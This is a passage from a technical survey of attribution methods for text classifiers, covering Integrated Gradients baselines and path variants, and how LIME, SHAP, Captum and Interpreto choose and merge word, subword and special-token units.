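The delta is an absolute difference, so a delta of 0.05 is a 1% error if the log-odds changed by 5 between the baseline and the text, but a 50% error if they changed by 0.1. It also checks only the total, so the delta can be small when errors on individual words cancel out.

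Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of its correct value, and they advise developers to check this and add steps if needed. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they explained by its strong non-linearity. On DistilBERT and film-review sentences, Sanyal and Ren measured an average error of 8.1% at 10 steps, 3.4% at 30, 1.2% at 100 and 0.7% at 300.

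Past a certain number of steps, though, the extra accuracy makes little difference to someone reading the highlights. Sanyal and Ren also deleted the top-scoring words and measured the effect on the prediction, and the results were almost the same from 10 steps to 300. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the same from 50 steps upwards, but chose 300 because the error in the total kept falling until about that point. Captum's default of 50 steps is a reasonable start if the user turns on the convergence delta.

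### Why completeness can't choose the baseline

For example, the function $F = x_1 x_2$ outputs 2 at the input (1, 2). From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1 along the path, and $x_1$ increases by 1, so its score is $1 \times 1 = 1$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 0.5, and $x_2$ increases by 2, so its score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

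With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change along the path, so it scores 0. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole path, so $x_2$ scores 2.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both rows satisfy completeness exactly, and the model outputs zero at both baselines, another property people look for in a baseline. Yet one row divides the credit equally and the other gives all of it to $x_2$. A delta of zero shows that the sum was computed correctly, but it is not evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

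Completeness doesn't determine the path either. Starting from (0, 0), we could raise $x_1$ to 1 and then $x_2$ to 2. The first step doesn't change the output because $x_2$ is still zero, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 1 and 1, which here match the straight-line result.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with min($x_1$, $x_2$), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. They admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They justify the straight line by symmetry, because among methods that follow a single path, only the straight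 line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

### Candidates for the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues say that the model's output at the baseline should be near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output being explained, and that the baseline should carry no signal of its own. The second condition rules out, for example, an image of a microscope subtly altered until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, because scores relative to that image would partly describe the alteration.

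The first condition needs care with text classifiers. A probability near zero is neutral in an image classifier with a thousand classes, but in a two-class sentiment classifier, a probability near zero for "positive" is a confident "negative". The neutral probability there is 0.5, which is zero on the log-odds scale. This is another reason to explain log-odds rather than probabilities.

The original recommendation was to start the path at the zero vector, as the limiting case of an unimportant word. The zero vector needs no special token, so it works with any model that has embeddings.

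The filler token [PAD], which brings texts in a batch to equal length, became the usual starting point in practice, and Sanyal and Ren use it. Its appeal is that it is a real token and stands for an empty place. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained, so it may lie close to some words and far from others by accident. He adds that a vector of zeros could also happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning.

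Enguehard prefers [MASK], the token that BERT and similar models learn to fill in during pre-training. Because [MASK] has stood in for every kind of word, its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also recommend [MASK], but their reason contradicts his. They suggest that padding does poorly because training has updated its embedding, whereas he objects to padding because training has not. Both claims can't be true of the same model, and neither he nor they check whether training updated the padding embedding.

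A text made entirely of [MASK] tokens is also unlike BERT's pre-training data. The token appears in pre-training, but it replaces only a small share of the words in each text.

The fourth candidate baseline is the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. It favours no particular word, but it is not the embedding of any word either. A user can also average the scores over many baselines, much as SHAP does with its background samples.

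Whichever of these fills the word positions, researchers often leave the special tokens unchanged. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every embedding except the start and end markers. Aghababaei and colleagues keep [CLS], [SEP] and any padding. These tokens have the same embeddings in the baseline and the input, so they score exactly zero, like $x_1$ in the second row of the table above. If a user passes in embeddings without a baseline, Captum uses zeros at every position, including the special tokens, so part of the total may go to [CLS] and [SEP].

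### What the measurements show

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on texts made up only of [MASK] or only of [PAD].

| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| [PAD] only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For texts of 25 tokens or more, the model's output is close to zero at the mask baseline but not at the padding baseline. If the output for a 50-token review were 3, the word scores would add up to 2.92 with masks and 2.31 with padding. At a length of 1, the two baseline outputs are equally far from zero, so the advantage of masks disappears for very short texts. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't say which model or output scale these figures describe, though values above 1 can't be probabilities. As the product example showed, an output of zero at the baseline doesn't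 guarantee sensible scores.

Enguehard's results are stronger evidence for [MASK]. He ran Integrated Gradients from both baselines on three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT) and three collections of film reviews. One of his measures is comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after he removes the top-scoring fifth of the words. A larger fall is better, and masks produced a larger one than padding in all nine combinations of model and collection, often by a wide margin. For DistilBERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, the fall was 0.445 with masks and 0.251 with padding.

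His log-odds measure also shows a large gap, but the comparison isn't fair. Gradient-times-input, a simpler method, has no baseline, so it should score the same in both sets of results. On BERT and SST-2, its log-odds score was −0.263 in one and −0.454 in the other, so something in the test must have changed along with the baseline. Its comprehensiveness score stayed at 0.092, so that measure is safer to rely on.

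Aghababaei and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in 2025. Their model, BERTAgent, is a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They tried all four baselines with 300 steps on tweets, film reviews and written accounts of verbal abuse. The differences were small, but [MASK] was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness. It was also the worst on sufficiency, at least when few words were kept. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes when only the top-scoring words remain. The zero vector, padding and the mean performed about equally well.

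[MASK] had the smallest error in the completeness check, with the zero vector slightly behind, but the zero vector gave the lowest baseline output at most text lengths. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore chose zero as the best compromise. In Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words, padding also did slightly better than masks on the logit.

The two larger comparisons differ in model, task and test procedure, and neither shows which of these accounts for their different results. For BERT-type sentiment classifiers, [MASK] has generally scored better on comprehensiveness, but this advantage did not hold for one regression model. A sensible precaution is to compute the scores from two baselines and distrust the score of any word whose sign or rank changes between them.

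### Models without a mask token

GPT-style models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. They have no [MASK] token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such models have no trained baseline. On their view, an attribution is valid only if the model was exposed during training to the kind of altered inputs the attribution uses. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks fail that condition, so the model's output reflects how it extrapolates rather than the effect of the missing word.

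The claim is accurate for ordinary next-token training, which doesn't teach a model what an absent word looks like. As fallbacks, Enguehard suggests padding for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest the zero vector or padding for GPT models, but both papers test only models that have a mask token. Padding is an especially weak choice because training normally excludes it from the loss and prevents other tokens from attending to it.

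It is less clear whether a trained baseline would give better scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline distorts the attributions of large language models and performs poorly on them. That fits the idea that a trained baseline would help, but the paper attributes this to unfamiliar inputs along the path, which a trained endpoint would not remove. On BERTAgent, [MASK] was the only one of the four candidate baselines with a trained meaning of "missing word", and it did worst on two of the three measures.

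Madsen and colleagues also have a stake in this because they built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked. Steerling-8B was therefore trained on fully masked text, whereas BERT wasn't. Their own input attribution method replaces one token with the mask and records the change in the logit, without using a path.

Autoregressive models usually lack a trained baseline because of how people train them, not because of their architecture. A developer who fine-tunes one as a classifier can give it a baseline by replacing random words with a reserved token during fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with masks.

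### A path through points that are not words

Each token in the vocabulary is an isolated point in an embedding space of several hundred dimensions, and a straight line from "good" to [PAD] will almost never pass through another token's point. So even with a perfect baseline, Integrated Gradients takes nearly all its gradients at points the classifier has never processed.

Sanyal and Ren measured the problem as the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word. They then proposed Discretized Integrated Gradients, which bends the path towards real words. The algorithm works backwards from the word in the text towards the baseline:

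1. It looks up the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, 500 of them in the main configuration, and picks one as an anchor.
2. It checks each of the anchor's coordinates. A coordinate that lies between the word's value and the baseline's value stays as it is. Any other coordinate moves to a value just inside that range.
3. The adjusted anchor becomes a point on the path, and the search begins again from the original anchor.

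One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range. Step 2 makes every coordinate move in only one direction along the path. Sanyal and Ren consider this necessary for approximating the integral with a sum. Enguehard disagrees and shows that a more general form of the integral allows paths whose coordinates reverse direction.

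Sanyal and Ren compared the methods with a padding baseline and 30 steps for the bent path. They reported that the new method beat Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On DistilBERT and SST-2, the average distance to a real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. People who ranked the highlights also preferred those from the new method, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

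The evidence that closeness to real words caused the improvement is weak. Anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary produced most of the improvement. On the IMDB reviews, the log-odds measure (lower is better) was −0.446 for Integrated Gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 with the best search. Across the nine combinations, the average correlation between distance and log-odds was only 0.32, and each correlation was calculated from just three methods.

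Bending the path also means that adding steps, the usual remedy for a large convergence delta, no longer works. More steps make the bent path longer instead of denser, so its error grew from 2.3% at 10 steps to 11.0% at 300. Sanyal and Ren fix this by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points on the path, and three rounds cut the error at 30 steps from 4.9% to 1.9%. The search also adds runtime, because each anchor depends on the one before it and the computer can't find them in parallel. Sinha Roy and Kundu put the total runtime at twice that of Integrated Gradients for the same number of steps.

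### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard instead criticises the straight path for moving all the words at once. Halfway along, the classifier processes a sentence in which every word's embedding is halfway to the baseline. Bending the path towards real words could make this worse, because a sentence made of words with nearby embeddings may mean something different.

His Sequential Integrated Gradients gives each word its own path. For word *i*, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original text with only that word replaced by [MASK], and the score of its coordinate *j* is

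$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

The method then adds up the coordinates of each word and divides by a common norm. Completeness now holds for each word separately, and Enguehard writes it out:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the change in the output when [MASK] replaces the word. Apart from the norm and the approximation error, masking each word in turn would therefore give the same score, with one ordinary model call per word and one for the original text. The integral also gives a value for each coordinate, but the method keeps only their sum. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include plain masking, so we can't tell from it whether the gradients help.

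Scores of this kind are also known to give zero to inputs that matter. Suppose $F = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and both inputs are 1, as in a review with two positive adjectives, either of which would be enough to make the review positive. Removing one input leaves the output at 1, so the sequential method scores both at zero. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives each 0.5. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 2), the scores are too high instead. Removing either input takes the output from 2 to 0, so each scores 2 before the division, and the sum is 4 for an output of 2.

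In Enguehard's tests with masks, the method has higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients in seven of nine combinations, and its results worsen much less when padding replaces the masks. These results are less surprising given that the method scores words by their removal and the test then removes them.

The sequential method takes longer on longer texts because each word needs its own set of steps. SST-2 sentences average about 25 words, so 10 steps per word take as long as 250 ordinary steps. With that same amount of computation on BERT, the sequential method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.373 and Integrated Gradients 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues found no such gain with a zero baseline on BERTAgent, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to about ten tokens. In their tests, the sequential method took roughly ten times as long.

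### Keeping the bent path close to the line

Sinha Roy and Kundu also use a bent path, but argue that the anchors in Discretized Integrated Gradients can fall far from the straight line and cluster together. Their method, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds an anchor among the words nearest to each point, and then adjusts the anchor's coordinates as Sanyal and Ren do. It also changes the baseline to [MASK].

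The paper's figures for Integrated Gradients on SST-2 match those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. The new method therefore had two advantages over Integrated Gradients, a different path and a different baseline, but the paper attributes its strong results to the path. Enguehard's figures for the same datasets and types of model make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Method | Baseline | Comprehensiveness on SST-2, DistilBERT | Comprehensiveness on SST-2, BERT |
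|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | [PAD] | 0.251 | 0.235 |
| Discretized | [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.292 |
| Sequential | [PAD] | 0.466 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.392 |
| Uniform Discretized | [MASK] | 0.389 | 0.293 |

The last row comes from Sinha Roy and Kundu and the others from Enguehard. Their results for Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline are nearly the same, so the two sets of experiments are roughly comparable. With a mask baseline, the straight path scores higher than both bent ones. On DistilBERT, changing the baseline raised the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.194, while bending the path but keeping the padding baseline raised it by 0.059.

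The uniform version is also the slowest of the bent paths. With 30 steps it takes about six times as long as Integrated Gradients, although Sinha Roy and Kundu report that 10 steps work just as well and take only twice as long. Its median completeness error on the sentiment datasets ranged from 15% to 31%, well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured still larger errors for the earlier discretized method, including 33% on DistilBERT and SST-2, where Sanyal and Ren had reported an average of about 5%. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't explain the discrepancy. A user with extra time would do better to try a second baseline on the straight path than to use a bent path.

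## Words, subwords and special tokens as the units of explanation

Integrated Gradients offers no choice of unit, because it computes gradients only for the tokens that reach the model. LIME and SHAP can remove text in pieces of any size, so someone has to choose how to split it. Most users accept the library's default, but these defaults differ so much that a four-word sentence can get five scores from one tool and eleven from another.

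### One sentence in three tools

A BERT classifier that ignores capital letters splits "ailments" in the sentence "I don't have ailments." into pieces because the word is not in its vocabulary. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives the pieces as "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

| Tool | Units that receive a score | Number |
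|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | I, don, t, have, ailments | 5 |
| SHAP with BERT's tokeniser | i, don, ', t, have, ai, ##lm, ##ents, full stop | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | the same nine, plus [CLS] and [SEP] | 11 |

LIME splits the text with the regular expression `\W+`, which matches any run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, and scores only the text between the matches. The matched characters stay in every altered copy, so LIME never scores an exclamation mark or an emoji, even one that decides the prediction, which is a serious gap for tweets.

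The pattern also splits "don't" at the apostrophe. Deleting "t" leaves "I don' have ailments", and deleting "don" leaves "I 't have ailments", so neither deletion produces the sentence without its negation. According to LIME's documentation, users can supply their own pattern or splitting function. Splitting at spaces keeps "don't" whole, but it also leaves punctuation attached to words, so "ailments" and "ailments." count as different words.

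SHAP's tutorial *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows three ways to set the units: pass in the model's own tokeniser, give the masker a pattern, or write a splitting function. With the model's tokeniser, the masker leaves the start and end markers in place in every masked copy of the text, so they score zero. The tutorial's splitting function cuts at each non-word character rather than at runs of them, so a comma followed by a space produces an empty unit between the two. The tutorial's example texts contain no punctuation, so the problem doesn't appear there.

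Integrated Gradients also scores the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP], which account for part of the total unless the baseline keeps them unchanged. If the output changes by 3.0 between the baseline and the text, and these two tokens account for 0.7, a display that hides them shows word scores that add up to only 2.3.

### When the tokeniser cuts the text again

LIME and SHAP usually pass altered copies of the text to the classifier as strings. In SHAP's tutorial, the model function takes a list of strings and runs the tokeniser on each one. Each altered copy is therefore tokenised again, and may be split differently from the original.

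BERT's tokeniser splits "ailments" into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents". It works from left to right, takes the longest piece it can find in its vocabulary, and keeps separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one. If the software deletes the characters "ai", "lments" is left, and "##lm" can't be its first piece because it can only continue a word. The model receives a different token there, with a different embedding. The deletion therefore removes "ai" and changes at least one other piece, and the score for "ai" includes both effects. Deleting "##ents" leaves the other pieces unchanged, because the tokeniser still splits "ailm" into "ai" and "##lm".

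With BERT, removing whole words usually leaves the tokens of the remaining words unchanged, because its tokeniser never joins characters across a space. RoBERTa's tokeniser includes the preceding space in the token, so a word that moves to the start of the text after a deletion can become a different token.

The LIME wrapper in ferret, a library that runs several explanation methods on the same model, is designed to make LIME's units match the model's. It converts the text to token ids and gives them to LIME as a line of numbers, each of which LIME treats as a word. After LIME hides some of the numbers, the wrapper replaces them with the mask token's id, decodes the ids into text and passes the text to the model. The units match, but the decoded text has to be tokenised again, so a fragment next to a mask can still change.

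That line of numbers also includes the special tokens. LIME can therefore mask [CLS], the position from which BERT classifiers usually compute the class, and the regression then estimates an effect for it. The wrapper then sets the scores of all special tokens to zero, so the user never sees that part of the fitted formula. The SHAP wrapper in ferret also sets these scores to zero, but this is harmless because SHAP's masker doesn't remove special tokens.

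Anyone using subword units can check for re-tokenisation by running a few altered copies of the text through the tokeniser and comparing the resulting tokens with the intended ones. The check takes a minute and is worth doing before interpreting the scores of word fragments.

### Merging subword scores into words

Readers want scores for whole words such as "ailments", so if the units are the model's tokens, such as "##lm", their scores have to be merged. Interpreto's *API* page lists five rules for gradient methods: sum, mean, maximum, minimum and "signed max", which, judging by its name, keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. The table applies three of these rules to invented scores.

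| Scores of the pieces | Sum | Mean | Largest by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (a single piece) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the sum preserves completeness, meaning that if the token scores add up to the change in the output, the word scores do too. In the top row, the sum and the largest score are equal only because −0.2 and 0.2 happen to cancel.

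The mean divides a word's contribution by its number of pieces. The word in the top row contributed 0.6 and the single-piece word in the bottom row contributed 0.5, but the mean reduces the first score to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The number of pieces has little to do with the prediction. It mostly reflects how common the word was in the text used to build the tokeniser's vocabulary, so names, technical terms and misspellings tend to have more pieces. A developer who uses the mean to check whether a classifier reacts to surnames would therefore tend to underestimate their contribution.

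Averaging is nevertheless common. Zafar and colleagues averaged the scores for the pieces of "ailments" and similar words before showing highlights to people, although they sum token scores to score a sentence. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, also suggest averaging as one option for words such as "Himalayas", which becomes "Himal" and "ayas" in their example. Neither paper compares averaging with summing.

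The sum also has a weakness, because it adds up the errors of the pieces. If the errors are independent and equally large, the total for a four-piece word has twice the typical error of a single piece. The cancellation in the third row is appropriate, because a word whose pieces score 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 contributed nothing overall according to the method. The rule that reports 0.5 hides this. Large piece scores with opposite signs suggest that the pieces interact, which is a good reason to try removing the whole word.

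Absolute values should come after merging. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models by topic, converts token-level Shapley values to word-level ones before taking absolute values, which it does to combine a word's scores across many texts. Taking absolute values first would turn the top row's 0.6 into 1.0 and would generally inflate the scores of words with many pieces.

If token scores don't add up to the change in the model's output, summing them into word scores won't make them complete. Raw gradients don't add up in this way without being multiplied by the input embeddings, which Interpreto does when its `input_x_gradient` option is on. The library's API page gives the default as off, but the *Interpreto* paper (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) gives it as on. Users who need scores that add up should therefore turn it on explicitly.

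### Merging afterwards or masking whole words

SHAP can also treat a word as one unit from the start and remove all its pieces together, which Amara and colleagues propose as a direction for future methods. This changes which texts the classifier processes and defines a different game in the game-theoretic sense, with words rather than their pieces as the players, so the scores can differ.

Suppose a tokeniser splits "unfunny" into "un" and "##funny", and a classifier gives the phrase "unfunny film" and its parts these invented logits for "positive".

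| Pieces left in the text | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| un | 0 |
| funny | 3 |
| film | 0 |
| un + funny | −2 |
| un + film | 0 |
| funny + film | 6 |
| un + funny + film | −2 |

With three units, the Shapley values are −3.5 for "un", 1.0 for "funny" and 0.5 for "film", so the pieces of "unfunny" sum to −2.5. With the two whole words as units, "unfunny" scores −2 and "film" scores 0. Both sets of values add up to −2, the logit of the phrase.

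"Film" gets a positive score in the first calculation because it strengthens "funny", a word that isn't in the text. Among the texts made of whole words, adding "film" never changes the model's output. The second calculation would be more useful to someone who wants to know what the word "film" did.

Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the units that produce it, and this determines the size of the gap. If an effect needs both pieces of a word and one other word, the pieces together receive two-thirds of it, whereas the same word as a single unit receives half. With four pieces, their combined share rises to four-fifths, while the single unit's share stays at half. Effects that involve only one piece of the word, or that lie wholly inside it, give the same total either way. Summing therefore tends to overstate the share of heavily split words in effects that combine several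 of their pieces with other words, while averaging understates these words' contribution.

The closest test of this is by Zafar and colleagues, who used sentences instead of words as the larger units. They trained four BERT-type models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. For each text, they calculated SHAP scores for sentences directly, by masking whole sentences, and indirectly, by summing token scores. They then deleted sentences in order of importance and recorded how much of the text they had to delete before the prediction changed. With the direct scores, they had to delete less of the text in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

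They also repeated each explanation ten times and compared the top quarter of units between runs. The median overlap was 12 to 67 points higher for directly scored sentences than for tokens. Most of that advantage disappeared when sentence scores were summed from token scores, with overlap ranging from 17 points lower to 13 points higher than for tokens. So the extra stability came from masking whole sentences, not from grouping token scores into sentences.

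The number of units explains much of this. A review with ten sentences has 1,024 combinations of sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,070 samples that Zafar and colleagues drew for such a text. The same review has hundreds of tokens, with far more combinations than anyone could practically sample, so the summed scores contained a lot of sampling noise. The direct scores had a further advantage because the deletion test removed whole sentences, as the direct method does.

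It is unclear whether highlighting sentences helps readers more than highlighting words. Zafar and colleagues asked people to judge film reviews, and accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% with sentences highlighted and 80% with words highlighted. On the harder task of spotting promotional Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 62%, 65% and 61% respectively. The paper describes the advantage of sentences over words as significant, but the direct comparison did not meet the paper's own corrected significance threshold on either dataset.

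Results from other settings conflict. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, for tasks that depend on words, removing whole spoken words gave much more reliable scores than merging fine-grained scores afterwards. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared merging token scores with treating each worked example in a language model's prompt as one unit, by averaging its token embeddings, and found minimal differences in nearly every case. The overall trends stayed the same when it merged scores by taking their maximum instead of their sum. Neither result transfers easily to subwords in a text classifier.

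*The Query Channel* (2026) uses information theory to suggest that very fine tokenisation may limit how well removal-based methods can recover faithful token scores, but leaves the empirical test to future work. No published experiment appears to change only the unit of explanation, from subwords to words, and measure how the ranking changes while the classifier, output, replacement and sampling stay fixed. Such an experiment would take little compute. On texts of about ten tokens, SHAP can evaluate every combination at both levels, which would eliminate sampling noise.

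### Repeated words

By default, LIME gives each distinct word one score, which can hide differences between uses of the same word. In one of SHAP's tutorial texts, the writer describes going from feeling "so hopeless" to "so damned hopeful". SHAP scores each position separately for the class "sadness", giving the first "so" −0.326 and the second −0.081. "From" also appears twice, and its scores have opposite signs, 0.145 in one place and −0.033 in the other.

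These scores are too small to act on. The choice between scoring by word and scoring by position matters more when the prediction depends on a repeated word. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "dull" anywhere and 0 otherwise, and the review contains it twice. "Dull" gets a Shapley value of 1 if both occurrences are scored as one word, but each occurrence gets 0.5 if they are scored by position. A user who asks whether the classifier depends on "dull" wants the single score, while a user who asks which sentence of the review determined the prediction needs scores by position.

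Giving each distinct word one score suits models that use only word counts, because these models ignore word positions. In longer texts, it distorts LIME's measure of distance, because removing thirty occurrences of "the" counts as removing only one word. LIME also treats "Not" and "not" as different words, whereas a BERT model that ignores capitals receives the same token for both.

Scoring by position increases the number of units, so the same 5,000 copies give noisier estimates. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) replaced LIME's sampling for networks that use word order. Its method, LIMSSE, draws 3,000 stretches of one to six consecutive words from the text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula with one weight for each position. Each stretch keeps its word order, but the classifier never processes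 more than six words at once, so the scores can't reflect a "however" that reverses the judgement of an earlier sentence.

### What the libraries allow

| Software | Default unit | Special tokens | Other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | distinct word | not in the text it cuts | word positions, characters, custom split |
| SHAP | token of the supplied tokeniser | stay in place, score 0 | pattern or custom tokeniser |
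| ferret's LIME and SHAP wrappers | model token | set to 0 | none |
| Captum, removal methods | set by the user | depend on the units chosen | words, phrases, sentences, any group |
| Captum, gradient methods | model token | scored unless the baseline keeps them | merging afterwards |
| Interpreto | word | scored only at the "all tokens" level | token, sentence |

Poché and colleagues made whole words the default unit in Interpreto because they consider subwords and special tokens hard to interpret. They compare five libraries and report that only Interpreto lets users control the unit. That seems accurate for the two ferret wrappers but not for SHAP, which accepts any splitting function, or for Captum.

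In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe an interface that lets users define the units. Their example prompt mentions a man living in Palm Coast, Florida. Removing only the token "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist, so they treat "Palm Coast" as one unit, and they suggest grouping the city and state because the two go together. They also mention a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", although "ending" is an unrelated English word. The interface is for models that generate text, but Captum's underlying removal methods also let users group features, so the same approach works for classifiers.

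At the word level, Interpreto masks whole words for LIME, Kernel SHAP and other removal methods, but for gradient methods it scores tokens and then merges the scores by word. Some of the disagreement between Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients at this level may therefore come from the different ways Interpreto handles words.

### Negation prefixes and Turkish suffixes

English often puts negation inside a word, as in "uninteresting" or "effortless". In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) checked how tokenisers handle 2,089 such words. Even the best tokeniser kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate piece only about 75% of the time. BERT's tokeniser splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al"; RoBERTa's into "antic", "l" and "inal"; and Llama 2's into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal".

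The models could recognise the negation despite poor splits. After fine-tuning, the smaller models distinguished negated words from other words with over 93% accuracy. For the larger models, Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splitting and correct answers on the negated words. Splitting still seems to have some effect, because hyphenating the words, as in "un-intended", improved both the splits and the accuracy of every large model they tested.

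They didn't compute attributions, but their results affect how attributions should be read. With RoBERTa, no piece of "anticlinal" corresponds to "anti", so no subword score can show what the prefix did. A high score on "antic" isn't a sign that the model confused the word with "antics" either, since models can evidently work out the meaning from badly split words. This is a good argument for using whole words as the units of explanation in English.

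This argument is weaker for Turkish, where one word can correspond to a whole English phrase. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example "gelmeyecekti", roughly "was not going to come", which consists of the verb "gel" and the suffixes "me", "yecek" and "ti". The suffix "me" marks negation, but a word-level score can't separate it from the verb, and removing the word removes both. The natural unit would be the morpheme, the smallest part of a word that has a meaning, but subwords are morphemes only if the tokeniser happens to split words at morpheme boundaries.

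Another of Altinok's examples shows that averaging can badly distort word scores. In "Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük" ("We left our houses and returned to Ankara"), a split along morphemes cuts "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") into four pieces and leaves "ve" ("and") as one. Taking the mean therefore divides the contribution of "evlerimizden" by four but leaves that of "ve" unchanged. LIME's default pattern keeps "evlerimizden" whole but cuts "Ankara'ya" at the apostrophe, so the suffix meaning "to" becomes a separate unit while the suffix meaning "from" does not.

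### Other scripts

LIME's default pattern causes larger errors in some other scripts. Python counts only letters, digits and the underscore as word characters, and this has consequences that follow directly from the rule:

- Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so everything between two punctuation marks becomes one unit.
- Persian writes an invisible separator inside many words. "Nemi-khāham" ("I don't want") has one after "nemi", the part with the negation, so LIME cuts it in two.
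- Hindi writes many vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Python doesn't count these signs as letters. LIME cuts the word "Hindi" into three bare consonants and never removes the vowels.

These errors assign scores to the wrong pieces of text, so changing how the scores are displayed cannot fix them. The user has to supply a word splitter for the language.

Right-to-left scripts pose a separate problem because the chart is unreadable even though the scores are sound. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, studied SHAP and LIME charts for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. Matplotlib, the plotting library behind the charts, drew the letters in the wrong order and, in the Arabic-based scripts, failed to join them. The classifiers used word counts, so subwords were not involved.

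To measure the damage, Zia and Malik rendered 200 words per language as chart labels, ran text-recognition software on the images, and compared the output with the original words. The character error rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the software recovered little of the original text. A common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, had an even higher error rate for Urdu, 0.998, because current Urdu fonts lack the special characters it relies on.

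Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in mid-2026, draws Arabic and Persian correctly by default. It also reverses the output of the old workaround in all four languages without raising an error, so code that produced readable Arabic charts before the upgrade may now produce backwards ones. Zia and Malik offer a package that gives the same results under both versions. Users who can't install it can print the words and scores as a plain list, which LIME returns through its `as_list` function, and read them in a program that displays the language correctly.

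## What replaces a removed word: mask tokens and background samples

When LIME or SHAP removes a word, the classifier still needs a complete input, so the software has to fill the gap or close it. For tables of numbers, SHAP fills the gap with values from a background sample. SHAP's standard text masker doesn't use a background sample, so there is no sample size to choose.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age, heart rate and other measurements. To remove the patient's age, SHAP takes the ages of the patients in the background sample, puts each one into the record in turn, runs the model on every version and averages the outputs:

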